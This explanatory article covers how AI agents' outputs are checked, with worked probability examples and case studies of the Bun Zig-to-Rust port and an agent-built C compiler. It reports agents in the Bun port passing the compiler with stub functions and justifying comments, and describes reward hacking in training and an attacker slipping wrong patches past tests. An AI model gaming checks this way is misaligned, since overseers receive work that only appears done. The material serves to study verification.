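# How the Work of AI Agents Is Checked, and How Ground Truth Affects Their Performance

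## What it means to check an agent's work

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works towards a goal by taking actions, such as editing a file, running a command or querying a database. The model works in an agent loop, in which it acts, observes the result, revises its work and decides whether to stop. The software around the model, called the harness, gives the model its tools, runs the loop and decides when to accept the work.

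A language model can write wrong code as fluently as right code, so the loop needs a way to tell them apart. A compiler, a test suite, a proof checker, a human reviewer or a second model can help. These checks differ greatly in the resources they require and the mistakes they miss.

Suppose an agent must write a function that takes a list of numbers and returns only the positive ones. The model writes a version, and the harness runs it on a few lists with correct results that someone has written down. If a result differs, the harness sends the failure message back to the model, which tries again. If every result matches, the loop ends. This task comes from HumanEval, a set of short Python problems. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) describes a wrong solution that passed the original tests. It turned decimals into whole numbers, so 2.5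 would come back as 2. The original tests contained only whole numbers, and only a larger set that included decimals revealed the mistake.

Errors in a data task can be harder to notice. Suppose a manager asks an agent for the value of all orders in March, and the agent writes a query that joins the company's table of orders to its table of payments. An order of 100 euros that the customer paid in two instalments now appears twice, so the query counts it as 200 euros. The query is valid, so the database returns a figure and no error message. A wrong result with no sign of failure is called a silent error. The agent could check for this one by counting the rows before and after the join, or by comparing its total with the company's accounts, but someone has to think of doing so.

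### Ground truth, checkers and oracles

Ground truth means the facts or required behaviour that determine whether an output is right or wrong. For the sales total, it is the orders that customers actually placed in March, and for the function, it is the correct output for every possible list. A specification is a statement, in ordinary or formal language, of what a program or analysis must do. "Return only the positive numbers" is a specification, though it leaves open how to handle list entries that are not numbers.

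A checker is anything that accepts or rejects an output. An oracle is a source that gives the correct result for an input, such as a trusted program that already does the same job. Some checkers compare the agent's output with an oracle's. Others use no oracle. For example, a compiler can reject a program without any information about what the program should compute.

Software testers worked on these problems long before language models existed. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces the term "test oracle" to a 1978 paper by William Howden. Testers often use the term for any procedure that separates correct from incorrect behaviour, which makes it a synonym for checker. The paper defines ground truth as an imaginary oracle that always gives the right answer, and notes that nobody has access to it except in trivial cases. Real checkers fall short of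 it by being unsound, which means they accept some wrong work, or incomplete, which means they reject some correct work. In general, no checker can be both sound and complete.

A checker makes a false acceptance, which is a failure of soundness, when it passes a wrong output, and a false rejection, which is a failure of completeness, when it fails a correct one. Machine-learning papers usually call these errors false positives and false negatives. Kaner, in *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*, calls them misses and false alarms, and concludes that testers should treat an oracle as a useful tool that sometimes leads to the wrong decision.

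A failed test usually proves more than a passed one. A function is correct only if it gives the right result for every possible input, so one wrong result proves it incorrect, while a passed test confirms only the inputs that someone tried. Edsger Dijkstra, a pioneer of programming theory, made the point in 1972 that testing can reveal bugs but can never show that there are none. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* explains that Dijkstra knew of an exception. If a function has a finite set of inputs, trying all of them does prove it correct, though few useful programs have a set small enough to test this way.

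A failed test shows that a solution is wrong only if the test itself is right. Stroebl and colleagues observed that some HumanEval descriptions don't specify how to handle unusual cases, so a solution can fail because it raises an error on an empty list when the test expects an empty list back. Checkers that compare answers with an answer key often reject correct ones, since "1/2" and "0.5" are different strings. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites an audit of 226,000 rejected answers in which 38.5% were correct. Tests of code tend to make the opposite mistake and accept wrong solutions. When researchers expanded HumanEval's tests 80-fold, measured success rates fell by as much as 28.9%.

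### How far to trust an accepted output

Someone who relies on an agent wants to know how likely an output is to be right once the checker has accepted it. Let p be the share of attempts that are correct, a the false acceptance rate (the share of wrong outputs that pass) and r the false rejection rate (the share of correct outputs that fail). Out of all attempts, a share p(1 − r) is correct and passes, and a share (1 − p)a is wrong and passes. The share of accepted outputs that are correct is therefore

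p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)a]

Suppose a checker accepts 10% of wrong outputs (a = 0.10) and rejects 5% of correct ones (r = 0.05). If an agent makes 1,000 attempts at tasks that suit it and gets 80% right (p = 0.80), 760 of the 800 correct outputs pass, as do 20 of the 200 wrong ones, so about 97% of the outputs that pass are correct. If the agent makes 1,000 attempts at harder tasks and gets 10% right (p = 0.10), 95 of the 100 correct outputs pass, as do 90 of the 900 wrong ones. The share of passing outputs that are correct falls to about 51%, even though the checker is the same.

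Acceptance multiplies the odds that an output is right by (1 − r)/a, which is 9.5 here. Removing every false rejection would raise the multiplier only to 10. Halving the false acceptances would double it to 19, and the share of accepted outputs that are correct on the hard tasks would rise from 51% to 68%. To raise that share to 95%, the checker could accept only about one in every 180 wrong outputs.

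The false acceptance rate also depends on the agent, since agents make different kinds of mistakes. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, measured how often wrong HumanEval solutions from 17 models pass the original tests. The rate rose with the strength of the model, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o, perhaps because a stronger model's remaining mistakes involve cases the tests do not cover. Stroebl and colleagues report that, among solutions that pass, those from weak models are wrong more often. Both findings can be true because a stronger model makes far fewer mistakes for the tests to miss. If the tests never reject a correct solution, a model that is right nine times in ten has about 97% correct among its accepted solutions even at a = 0.31, while a model that is right one time in ten has only about 88% at a = 0.015.

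The usual response to a low success rate is to try again until an output passes. If the attempts are independent and p stays the same, retrying doesn't make a passing output any more likely to be correct. In Iyengar's exact expression, the chance of ending up with a correct output after N attempts is the share from the formula above multiplied by the chance that at least one attempt passes. Only the second factor grows with N. For the hard tasks, with p = 0.10, the results are as follows.

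| Attempts allowed | Tasks with an accepted output | Accepted and correct | Accepted and wrong | Share of accepted outputs that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.5% | 9.5% | 9.0% | 51% |
| 10 | 87.1% | 44.7% | 42.4% | 51% |
| 20 | 98.3% | 50.5% | 47.8% | 51% |

Ten attempts deliver more than four times as many correct answers as one attempt, and more than four times as many wrong ones.

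On a mixture of easy and hard tasks, retrying makes the accepted outputs less trustworthy. Suppose half the tasks have p = 0.80 and half have p = 0.10. After one attempt each, 89% of the accepted outputs are correct, because most of them come from easy tasks. After many attempts, nearly every hard task has produced an output that passes, and the share that is correct drops to 74%. Stroebl and colleagues saw this pattern on HumanEval. They drew 200 solutions per task, gave one point for a correct accepted solution, and subtracted between zero and eight points for a wrong one. With a four-point penalty, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they tested, even without counting computing time, and with a high enough penalty it was zero.

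When an agent reads a failure message, its attempts are no longer independent. The message can raise p on the next try, so the accepted output deserves more trust. It can also lead the model to patch only the case that failed and leave the underlying mistake in place, and then the false acceptance rate rises too.

Repeating the check also has limits, because different checkers can miss the same errors. Iyengar compared one verdict from a randomly chosen AI judge with the majority of nine verdicts. On a set of mathematics problems, the majority accepted slightly more of the correct answers (95.5% against 93.1%) but also more of the wrong ones (53.4% against 50.7%), so the multiplier (1 − r)/a fell. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges in the pool. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the extra verdicts helped, because the majority rejected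 more wrong answers. Combining different kinds of checkers looks more promising. Jain (2026), in *Synthesizing Executable Specifications to Improve AI Programming Agents*, had checkers choose among up to 26 attempts at each task in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source projects. The chosen attempts solved 43.7% of tasks when the checker ran newly generated tests, 42.8% when a model read the agent's record without running anything, and 51.0% when the two were combined.

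### When checking is easier than producing

All of this assumes that a check is available and takes less effort than doing the work again, which is often true. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei uses "asymmetry of verification" to mean that some tasks are much easier to check than to solve. A sudoku, for example, takes much longer to fill in than to check. Other tasks take about as much effort to check as to do. Wei's examples include adding two 900-digit numbers and writing some data-processing programs, where following someone else's code takes as long as writing it. Some claims, such as that a diet works, can be made in a sentence but take years to check.

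People can improve the asymmetry by doing work in advance. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to mark, and a thorough set of tests spares the reviewer from reading the code. Wei goes on to propose a "verifier's law": the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. The law rests on five conditions:

- Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Checking a solution takes seconds.
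- Many solutions can go through the check at once.
- The verdict tracks the real quality of the solution closely.
- The check can rank solutions by how good they are, beyond a plain pass or fail.

Andrej Karpathy makes a similar argument in *Verifiability*, with three requirements. A task must be resettable, so that a new attempt can start; efficient, so that many attempts are possible; and rewardable, so that an automatic process can score each one. He argues that traditional software automates what people can specify, while neural networks automate what people can verify. This would explain why models have advanced quickly in mathematics and code and more slowly in work that depends on strategy or context. Karpathy's list does not include Wei's fourth condition, the accuracy of the verdict. The acceptance formula suggests that this accuracy matters a great deal, at least on hard tasks.

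Experiments with language models support much of the asymmetry. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) compared how well models solve tasks with how well they judge solutions. Judging was easier for sudoku and 3SAT logic puzzles, but not for multiplying matrices or recalling facts, where a checker needs much the same knowledge as a solver. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had three models judge the individual steps of their own solutions to very hard mathematics problems. The models consistently judged more steps correctly than they had got right. That is a low bar, though, because a model could match its own success rate by approving every step.

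### A reward in training, feedback at run time

Ground truth can improve an agent's work in two ways, and errors in the checker do different damage in each. One is through training. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of open language models, introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". In this method, the model answers a problem many times, a program checks each answer, and training makes the answers that pass more likely. Earlier methods scored the answers with a second neural network trained on human preferences.

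In this setting a noisy checker can still be useful. A correct answer earns a reward with probability 1 − r and a wrong one with probability a. Gupta and Joshi explain that the learning signal is the difference between these two probabilities, 1 − r − a. For the checker with a = 0.10 and r = 0.05, that is 0.85, regardless of p. Random errors therefore weaken the signal without reversing it. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained a model on short Python problems and deliberately inverted the test results for whole groups of answers. With 20% of groups inverted, the average score stayed within one percentage point of normal training, and with 30%, within about two, though the uncertainty was wide enough to allow somewhat larger losses. At 40%, performance dropped substantially.

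Training fails badly when the model can learn to trigger the checker's errors. In one controlled experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, a checker wrongly rewarded answers containing the word "python", and the model's success rate fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. The evidence is narrow. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and none had measured how checker errors affect training on long agent tasks.

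The other route is feedback at run time, when the agent consults a check while it works. Random errors in the check do not average out here, because someone receives each result it wrongly accepts as finished work. The available checks also tend to be weaker. Kim, in *Rethinking Verifiability*, points out that training can use privileged information, such as an answer key, which nobody has for a new problem. An agent with only written instructions must devise its own tests from them, although it may be able to split the problem into parts that are easier to check. Devising tests is itself a form of production. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) distinguishes applying a given standard, which takes judgement, from writing one, which means generating it from scratch, with the same risk of leaving something out.

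Checks during training and checks at run time can be combined. Jain's agent DeepSWE, trained with test results as its only reward, solved 42.2% of SWE-bench Verified tasks in a single attempt. It solved 59% when run-time checks were used to choose among 16 attempts.

### Is checking really easier?

Critics of the asymmetry argue that its standard examples are hand-picked. Sudoku, for instance, belongs to NP, a class of problems defined, roughly, by having solutions that are quick to check. For other tasks, checking can be harder than producing a solution. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no algorithm can decide for every possible program whether it will stop. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) gives the more practical example of code security. Writing a piece of code may be simple, but making sure that it has no security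 holes can require a full audit or a formal proof.

The hard cases involve an adversary, or a check that must cover all possible inputs. A person who asks for a program that stops does not need a way to tell whether every possible program stops. They can reject any program if it is unclear whether it stops, and ask for a simpler one or one that comes with a proof. Security is also easier to check when another reviewer has already found a specific flaw, since confirming a flaw is usually much easier than finding it. But confirming and repairing flaws does not establish that none remain.

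The reply only partly applies to AI agents, because their ordinary work often has one or both of these features. A claim that a function works is a claim about all its inputs. An agent that keeps trying until a fixed set of tests passes acts as an adversary, even without bad intentions, because it is also searching for whatever those tests fail to catch. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of SWE-bench Verified in which an automated attacker got a patch known to be wrong past the tests on 18.4% of sampled tasks in one attempt, and on 28.5% when it could keep trying.

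## Compiler errors and an existing test suite: the port of Bun from Zig to Rust

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript and TypeScript code outside a web browser. It also installs packages, bundles code for websites and runs tests. People download it more than 22 million times a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in the programming language Zig. In May 2026, AI agents translated its 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust in 11 days.

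Most public information about the port comes from *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026). Sumner has an interest in the outcome. Sumner works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and the agents ran on a pre-release version of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. But Bun's code and bug reports are public, so outsiders can check parts of the account.

The agents had two ready-made checks, the Rust compiler and Bun's test suite, which catch very different mistakes.

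### What a compiler can establish

A compiler translates source code into a program that a machine can run, and it rejects code that breaks the rules of the language. Many of these rules concern types, which are kinds of values, such as numbers or text. A type checker looks for places where the code uses one type but needs another. Rust's compiler includes a type checker, while Python programmers can run a separate one, such as mypy. Unlike a test, a type checker also examines code that handles rare situations nobody has tried.

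The following Rust function compiles:

```rust
fn price_after_discount(price: f64, percent: f64) -> f64 {
    price * percent / 100.0
}
```

For a price of 80 euros and a discount of 25%, the function returns 20, which is the size of the discount, when the customer should pay 60. The compiler checks that the function takes two numbers and returns a number. Only the function's name indicates what that number should mean, and the compiler does not interpret names. A programmer could catch some mix-ups by defining separate types for euros and percentages, but this formula would still compile, and it would take a test to expose the error.

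Rust's compiler also checks how a program uses memory, which was Sumner's main reason for the port. A running program reserves pieces of memory and has to release, or "free", each one exactly once. In Zig, the programmer does this by hand. This is unusually difficult in Bun, because a garbage collector frees the JavaScript values automatically while Bun's own code must free the rest. Many of the bugs on Sumner's list were use-after-frees, where the program uses memory it has already released; double-frees, where it releases the same memory twice; or leaks, where it never releases the memory, often because the programmer forgot about a rarely used error path.

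In ordinary "safe" Rust, code with a use-after-free or a double-free does not compile, because the compiler tracks which part of the code owns each value and how long other parts may refer to it. Code that leaks memory can still compile, but leaks are much harder to cause by accident because Rust frees a value automatically when its owner goes out of scope. Code that reads past the end of a list also compiles in many cases, but the program crashes when it attempts the read, which prevents memory corruption.

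These rules also reject some correct programs. Rust generally forbids code from changing a value through one reference while another reference to it is in use, even when doing so would be harmless. The porting guide for Bun therefore allowed agents to rearrange code that worked in Zig, for example by copying the length of a list before changing the list.

Rust also lets programmers use raw memory addresses and call C functions inside blocks marked `unsafe`, where the compiler accepts these operations without checking that they are safe. A mistake there can cause any of the memory errors above, and can corrupt memory that safe code uses later. In July 2026, about 27,000 of the roughly 780,000 lines of Rust in Bun were inside unsafe blocks. Sumner notes that 78% of the blocks are a single line, such as one call to a C library. The small share of lines understates the risk, because these blocks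 are where Rust interacts with code that its compiler does not check. Before the port, about a fifth of Bun was C++, and Bun also contains Apple's JavaScript engine, JavaScriptCore.

### From a porting guide to code that compiles

Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how each common pattern in the Zig code should look in Rust. Claude turned the conversation into a porting guide. Gergely's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* gives the guide's length as about 600 lines. The plan was to translate the code mechanically, keeping Bun's structure and behaviour, so that a reader could compare each Rust file with its Zig original.

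Rust code must specify how long each piece of memory has to last, which the Zig code mostly left unstated. Agents went through every field of every data structure, traced how the code used it and proposed a lifetime. Two other agents reviewed each proposal, and the results went into a table for the translating agents to consult. Sumner read over the guide and the table.

After a trial on three files, the agents started on all 1,448. Within two minutes they were interfering with each other's work, because several ran version-control commands that set aside or discarded uncommitted changes in a shared folder. Sumner banned those commands and anything slow, including Rust's build tool. The agents then worked in four copies of the code, with 16 agents on each, or about 64 at once. At the peak they wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. Two reviewing agents read every line, and another agent applied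 their corrections.

So the agents wrote the whole first draft without compiler feedback, and none of it worked yet. A compiler would have helped little at this point, because each file depended on others that did not exist in Rust. Gergely estimates that the translation took about two days.

The next list of tasks came from the compiler's errors. Sumner wanted to divide the Rust code into about 100 crates, which are units that Rust compiles separately. Crates cannot depend on each other in a circle, but parts of the Zig code did. After the agents removed these circular dependencies, the compiler reported about 16,000 errors.

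For each crate, the harness ran the compile check once and saved the errors, grouped by file. One agent fixed them, two reviewed the changes and a fourth applied the corrections. The agents did not rerun the compiler after each edit, because 64 agents doing so would have slowed each other down. A compiler error usually gives the file, the line and the broken rule, so the harness could divide the errors among agents without anyone diagnosing them first. According to Gergely, this stage took about 12 hours, mostly overnight.

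The agents also removed some errors without fixing the code. Told to get all the crates to compile, they replaced some failing functions with stubs, which are placeholders that have the right types but don't do the work, and wrote long comments to justify workarounds. The compiler accepts a stub just as it accepts a correct function. Sumner added a rule for the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and within a few hours the stubs and comments stopped appearing.

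### Separate reviewers and a human monitor

During the port, no agent reviewed its own changes. The reviewers were also instances of Claude, but they saw only the change, not the author's reasoning, and were instructed to assume that the code was wrong.

Sumner describes a bug they caught in code that compiled without errors. When Bun closes a connection to another process on Windows, it uses a C library called libuv, which finishes closing the connection slightly later and keeps the connection's memory address until then. The new Rust code freed that memory immediately, so libuv would have used freed memory and then freed it a second time. Rust's compiler could not detect this because it does not check what a C library does with an address. The fix was to turn off Rust's automatic freeing for this value and let libuv free the memory.

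Sumner's examples show that the reviewers found real mistakes, including some that the compiler had accepted. The examples do not show the reviewers' false acceptance rate, which would require a count of the mistakes they missed.

Sumner watched the agents' output for most of the 11 days. When a mistake recurred, he changed the loop's instructions to prevent it instead of correcting the code by hand. There were about 50 of these loops. He also read much of the Rust code beside the Zig original and checked that the reviewers were noticing differences between the two. Nobody read all of the final change, which added 1,009,272 lines.

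### Why the tests survived the change of language

Once the code compiled, the agents tried to run it, starting with the command that prints Bun's version number. The program crashed on startup. The harness saved the error report from each failing command and passed it to an agent, which had to fix the error, and two reviewers again checked the fix. The most important command was `bun test`, because it runs Bun's own test suite.

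Bun's developers had written that suite in TypeScript, the language of Bun's users. Each test runs TypeScript code on Bun and compares the result with the expected one, without referring to the Zig code inside, so the same tests could run unchanged on the Rust version. Tests written in Zig would also have needed translating, and an agent that misunderstood a function could have repeated the misunderstanding in its test. Willison (2026), in a commentary also called *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, said the suite served as a conformance suite, a set of tests that any implementation of the same behaviour should pass.

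The agents worked through the tests in batches of about 100 files. Some tests opened as many network connections as the machine allowed, and others wrote gigabytes to disk or started 10,000 processes. Sumner limited the tests' memory and processor time, but the machine still ran out of disk space and crashed several times. The work then moved to Bun's continuous integration servers, which build and test the program on each type of machine. In two days the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23. All tests passed on Linux a day and a half later, and Windows was the last platform where they all passed.

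Sumner would merge the port only if 100% of the test suite passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor. On Debian Linux alone, the suite had 60,624 tests containing 1,386,826 comparisons. He reports that the team skipped or deleted no tests. He also confirmed by hand that the tests were running, which matters because a test that never runs also produces no failures. He merged the port on 14 May.

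A failed test did not always mean that the new code was worse. One test gave Bun a configuration file with 25,000 levels of nesting and expected an error, because the Zig version ran out of stack, a type of working memory. The Rust version needed less stack and could read the file, so the test failed. The test's original purpose was to make sure that Bun did not crash, and the Rust version met it. The failure was a false rejection, because the test treated a limitation of the Zig version as required behaviour.

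At Anthropic's public prices, the model usage up to the merge would have cost about $165,000. Sumner estimates the same work would have taken three engineers who knew the code about a year, and says they would never have done it. The $165,000 does not include Sumner's time or the years of work that went into the test suite. Gergely's conditions for repeating the project elsewhere include a very thorough test suite, a motivated engineer who knows the code, and a willingness to spend heavily on an uncertain result.

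### Were the tests enough?

Andrew Kelley, the creator of Zig, thinks the case for the port is contradictory. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (Kelley, 2026), he points out that the test suite had failed to catch the many bugs that Sumner complained about in the Zig version, and asks why anyone should trust the same suite to check a million lines that nobody has reviewed.

The Rust compiler covers some of what the tests missed. Many bugs on Sumner's list appeared only with unusual timing, such as resetting a compression stream while a write was still in progress. Tests seldom reproduce such conditions, but safe Rust rules out many of these errors even without a test. Sumner also disputes that the code was unreviewed, pointing out that two agents read every line. Whether that counts as review depends on how many mistakes such agents miss.

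Kelley's objection is stronger for mistakes unrelated to memory. A translation can change any behaviour that no test covers, and the compiler will usually accept the change. By 8 July, Sumner's team had found and fixed 19 regressions, things that worked in the Zig version but broke in the Rust one. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently.

One involved an assertion, a line that stops the program if some condition is false. Evaluating this condition also registered a file with the tool that refreshes a web page as a developer edits it. Zig always evaluated the condition, but the agents used a Rust form of assertion that the compiler removes, with everything inside it, from the version that users receive. Only the developers' debug version still registered the file.

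In another case, an agent temporarily set a value to 64 that had been 2,048, and left a comment saying that a later phase would supply the real one. No one replaced it before the merge, so Bun's limit on stored long file names fell from 8.4 million to 270,272, and real projects reached it. The compiler could not detect the mistake because both values were valid whole numbers, and the test suite passed with the wrong one.

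Sumner writes that a change of this size could not ship without regressions, and he never argued that the tests would catch them all. He did not release the port to all users when he merged it. It first went through 11 rounds of AI security review and was continuously fuzzed, meaning that a program fed it huge numbers of generated inputs to look for crashes. After 100 billion runs of Bun's parsers, fuzzing had led to about 15 proposed fixes. Kelley questions Sumner's statement that the team had also fuzzed the Zig version, and says that Bun's developers told him they were not fuzzing anything.

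Further evidence came from real use. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, switched to the Rust version on 17 June, and Sumner says hardly anyone noticed. Willison found the names of 563 Rust source files in his copy of Claude Code, which supports the claim that the new version was in use. Prisma, a company that runs customers' applications on Bun, had struggled with memory leaks and with database connections that did not recover after a pause. Sumner quotes a Prisma engineer who said the Rust version passed tests for both problems.

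The stable release, *Bun 1.4* (2026), followed on 20 August. Two weeks later, the notes for the next version, *Bun v1.4.1* (2026), listed at least 13 fixes for regressions in 1.4.0. For example, some network requests had timed out too early, and a command for deleting a folder and its contents had raised an error. The notes do not separate mistakes in the translation from mistakes in the many features and fixes that the team also added in 1.4.0. Ordinary development on Bun causes regressions too. The notes for version 1.4.2 describe two that came from 1.4.1.

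Sumner counted 128 bugs that were present in the last Zig version but fixed in the Rust version by July. One leaked about 3 MB of memory each time a program used Bun to bundle code. Kelley replies that bugs disappear mainly because engineers spend time on them, and that the team could have made many of the same improvements in Zig. Sumner reports that the team had tried to fix the bundling leak in Zig but was not confident enough to merge the fix, because Zig does not free memory automatically. Nobody gave the Zig version the same attention over the same months, so we can't tell from the count how much of the improvement came from the change of language and how much from the extra work.

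### Experiments on compiler feedback

The port also does not show how much the compiler's messages helped the agents, compared with the tests, the reviewers or the model's own skill. In *Grading the Graders*, Yin (2026) tried to measure the value of a type checker directly. A model attempted the 164 Python problems of HumanEval and six harder ones that Yin wrote, under three conditions: with type hints removed from the problem, with type hints present, and with type hints plus one round of messages from the type checker mypy.

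The model solved all 170 problems without type hints, so neither the hints nor the checker could improve on that score. It failed only once, on one of Yin's own problems, in the condition with type hints but no type checker. Mypy reported an error there that the tests had missed, and the model fixed it after one round of feedback. A useful type checker would do this, but the model had solved the same problem without hints, so the difference could be due to chance. Yin used one model, drew one solution per problem and relied on HumanEval's tests, which have only three to five assertions for most problems. He calls the result inconclusive and the design a failed experiment. A better test would need problems that the model often gets wrong.

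Compiler feedback has a larger role in ComPilot, a system that speeds up loops in scientific programs. In *Agentic Auto-Scheduling*, Merouani, Kara Bernou and Baghdadi (2025) gave a language model a loop and a list of standard ways to restructure it, such as running parts in parallel or changing the order of nested loops. The model proposes a sequence of changes but never writes the new code. A compiler checks how the loop's steps depend on earlier ones to determine whether the changes would preserve the program's results. If so, the compiler applies them and the system times the new version.

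The model then receives one of five types of message:

- The proposal breaks the format or a basic precondition.
- The proposal would change the program's results.
- The compiler cannot find suitable values for one of the changes.
- The compiler crashed.
- The new version works, and is faster or slower by a stated factor.

On 150 test cases, made from 30 programs at five data sizes, a typical run made the code 2.66 times as fast. Taking the best of five runs raised this to 3.54 times. Both figures compare the finished program with the original, so they measure the effect of the whole system, not the feedback alone. The model tended to stop too early, either after one large improvement or after several failures, and the harness could prompt it to continue.

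Retrying is much safer with ComPilot than in the HumanEval examples, where more attempts also produced more wrong answers that passed. ComPilot's compiler rejects restructurings that would change the results, so extra attempts mostly just take more time. The compiler can detect these changes because the original loop defines the correct results and the model can only choose from a short list of changes. The agents that ported Bun could write any Rust code, so a successful compile was far weaker evidence that their code was correct.

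## A trusted program to compare with: the C compiler built by sixteen agents

The agents that ported Bun started from a working program and its tests. In February 2026, three months before that port was merged, the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini described a project in which agents wrote a C compiler. These agents had no earlier version to translate, but Carlini could use an existing C compiler as an oracle.

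Sixteen agents, all running the then-new Claude Opus 4.6, worked on the compiler for two weeks. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* puts the cost at just under $20,000 for nearly 2,000 sessions. The compiler has about 100,000 lines of Rust. It can build version 6.9 of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, for three processor families, though it needs some help from another compiler on one of them. It also compiles the database PostgreSQL and the game Doom, and it passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites. Passing such tests does not show that a compiler can handle large programs. The previous model, Opus 4.5, had produced one that passed large test suites but could not compile any big real project.

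### An endless loop

Each agent ran in a loop, a few lines of code that started a new session with the same instructions whenever the previous one ended. The instructions told the agent to divide the problem into small pieces, keep track of its work and continue until the compiler was perfect. The loop had no stopping condition, although one agent accidentally ended its own loop by shutting down the program that ran it.

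Every session began with no memory of earlier ones, so the agents kept notes on their progress and failed attempts in shared files. No agent coordinated the others. An agent claimed a task by putting a text file named after it in a shared folder. If two agents tried to claim the same task, the version-control system Git forced the second to choose a different one. When an agent finished, it merged the others' changes with its own, uploaded the result and removed the task's file.

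Nobody supervised the agents as they wrote, so the tests largely determined what they worked on. Carlini wrote that the checker had to be "nearly perfect", or the model would solve the wrong problem. He gathered existing test suites, wrote scripts that built open-source programs with the new compiler, and added tests when he saw the agents repeat a mistake. Most of his effort went into the tests and the rest of the agents' environment, and the $20,000 does not include his time. InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* quotes a critic who said that an engineer had to keep redesigning the tests and working around obstacles.

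### Using GCC to find the faulty files

While many separate tests were failing, each agent could work on a different one. Later, each worked on compiling a different small open-source project. The Linux kernel was harder to divide up because its many files form one program. All 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes.

Carlini got the agents working in parallel again by using GCC, an established C compiler known to compile Linux correctly. His harness compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the new compiler. If the combined kernel worked, the new compiler had compiled its files correctly. If the kernel failed, the problem was in those files, and the harness could switch some of them to GCC and try again.

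The test was whether the kernel worked. Comparing the two compilers' machine code would not have helped, because two correct compilers usually translate the same file differently.

Suppose a kernel has 1,024 files and the new compiler miscompiles exactly one of them. The harness compiles 512 files with the new compiler and the rest with GCC. If the kernel fails, the bad file is among those 512, and if it works, the bad file is among the rest. Each build halves the number of files left to search, so ten builds are enough to find the bad one. Trying the files one at a time could take up to 1,023 builds.

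Random selection also gives the agents different bugs to work on. Suppose 16 of the 1,024 files are bad and each agent gives the new compiler 64 files chosen at random. Each selection contains one bad file on average, and about 65% of selections contain at least one. Most agents therefore have a bug to fix, often a different one from the other agents'.

Halving can fail when two files cause a problem only together. For example, the code for one file might leave stray bits in a memory location, while the code for the other wrongly relies on those bits being zero. If GCC compiles either file, the kernel works. Carlini found such pairs with delta debugging, a method that removes smaller and smaller groups of files from the failing set and puts a group back if the failure disappears without it. The table shows how this could work with eight files, when files 2 and 7 fail only together.

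| Files compiled by the new compiler | Result | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 8 | Fails | Try each half |
| 1 to 4 | Works | Try the other half |
| 5 to 8 | Works | Go back to all eight and remove two at a time |
| 3 to 8 | Works | Put 1 and 2 back |
| 1, 2, 5, 6, 7, 8 | Fails | Leave out 3 and 4 |
| 1, 2, 7, 8 | Fails | Leave out 5 and 6, then remove single files |
| 2, 7, 8 | Fails | Leave out 1 |
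| 2, 7 | Fails | Stop, because each file works without the other |

### Test output for a model to read

Carlini also had to change how the tests reported their results. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and thousands of lines of test output crowd out more useful information. His harness printed a few lines at most and saved the details in log files. It put each error on one line with the word ERROR and the reason, so an agent could find it with a text search. The harness also calculated summary statistics in advance.

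The agents had no sense of time either, and could spend hours running tests instead of fixing the compiler. Carlini added a fast option that ran a random 1% or 10% of the tests. Each agent always got the same sample, so it could tell when a test that had passed before started to fail. Different agents got different samples, so together they covered more of the suite. If 16 agents each draw 10% of the tests independently, they cover about 81% of the suite, but only about 15% if each draws 1%.

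Near the end of the project, new features often broke old ones. Carlini set up a continuous integration system and stricter rules to stop the agents from breaking existing code. But when he tried to remove the compiler's last limitations, fixes and new features still frequently broke existing functionality.

### Testing the compiler with random programs

The most dangerous compiler bugs are miscompilations, in which the compiler accepts a valid program and silently turns it into one that does the wrong thing. John Regehr, a computer scientist whose research group built two tools for finding miscompilations, Csmith and YARPGen, tried both on the new compiler. Both tools generate random C programs. Only YARPGen also predicts what each program should print, so Csmith's users rely on differential testing, in which they compile the same program with two compilers, run both versions and compare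 the results.

Regehr (2026) started from a public bug report in which the new compiler had miscompiled 14 of 101 programs generated by Csmith and 5 of 101 generated by YARPGen. One bug he found could make the compiler treat −8 as negative in unsigned arithmetic, which has no negative numbers. In 32-bit unsigned arithmetic, C requires the value to wrap around to 4,294,967,288. Regehr used another tool to shrink each failing program to a few lines, and OpenAI's coding agent Codex then fixed the bug. After 11 fixes, he ran about 200,000 new programs from each generator overnight and found no miscompilations. If more than about one in 67,000 YARPGen programs still triggered a bug, a run that long would have had less than a 5% chance of finding none. The result is little evidence about features of C that the generators do not use.

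In a later essay, *Zero-Degree-of-Freedom LLM Coding using Executable Oracles* (Regehr, 2026), he puts the number of miscompilation bugs at 34 and argues that the compiler would not have had them if the agents had used the two generators from the start. Each generator can produce practically unlimited tests, while the agents' test suites were fixed.

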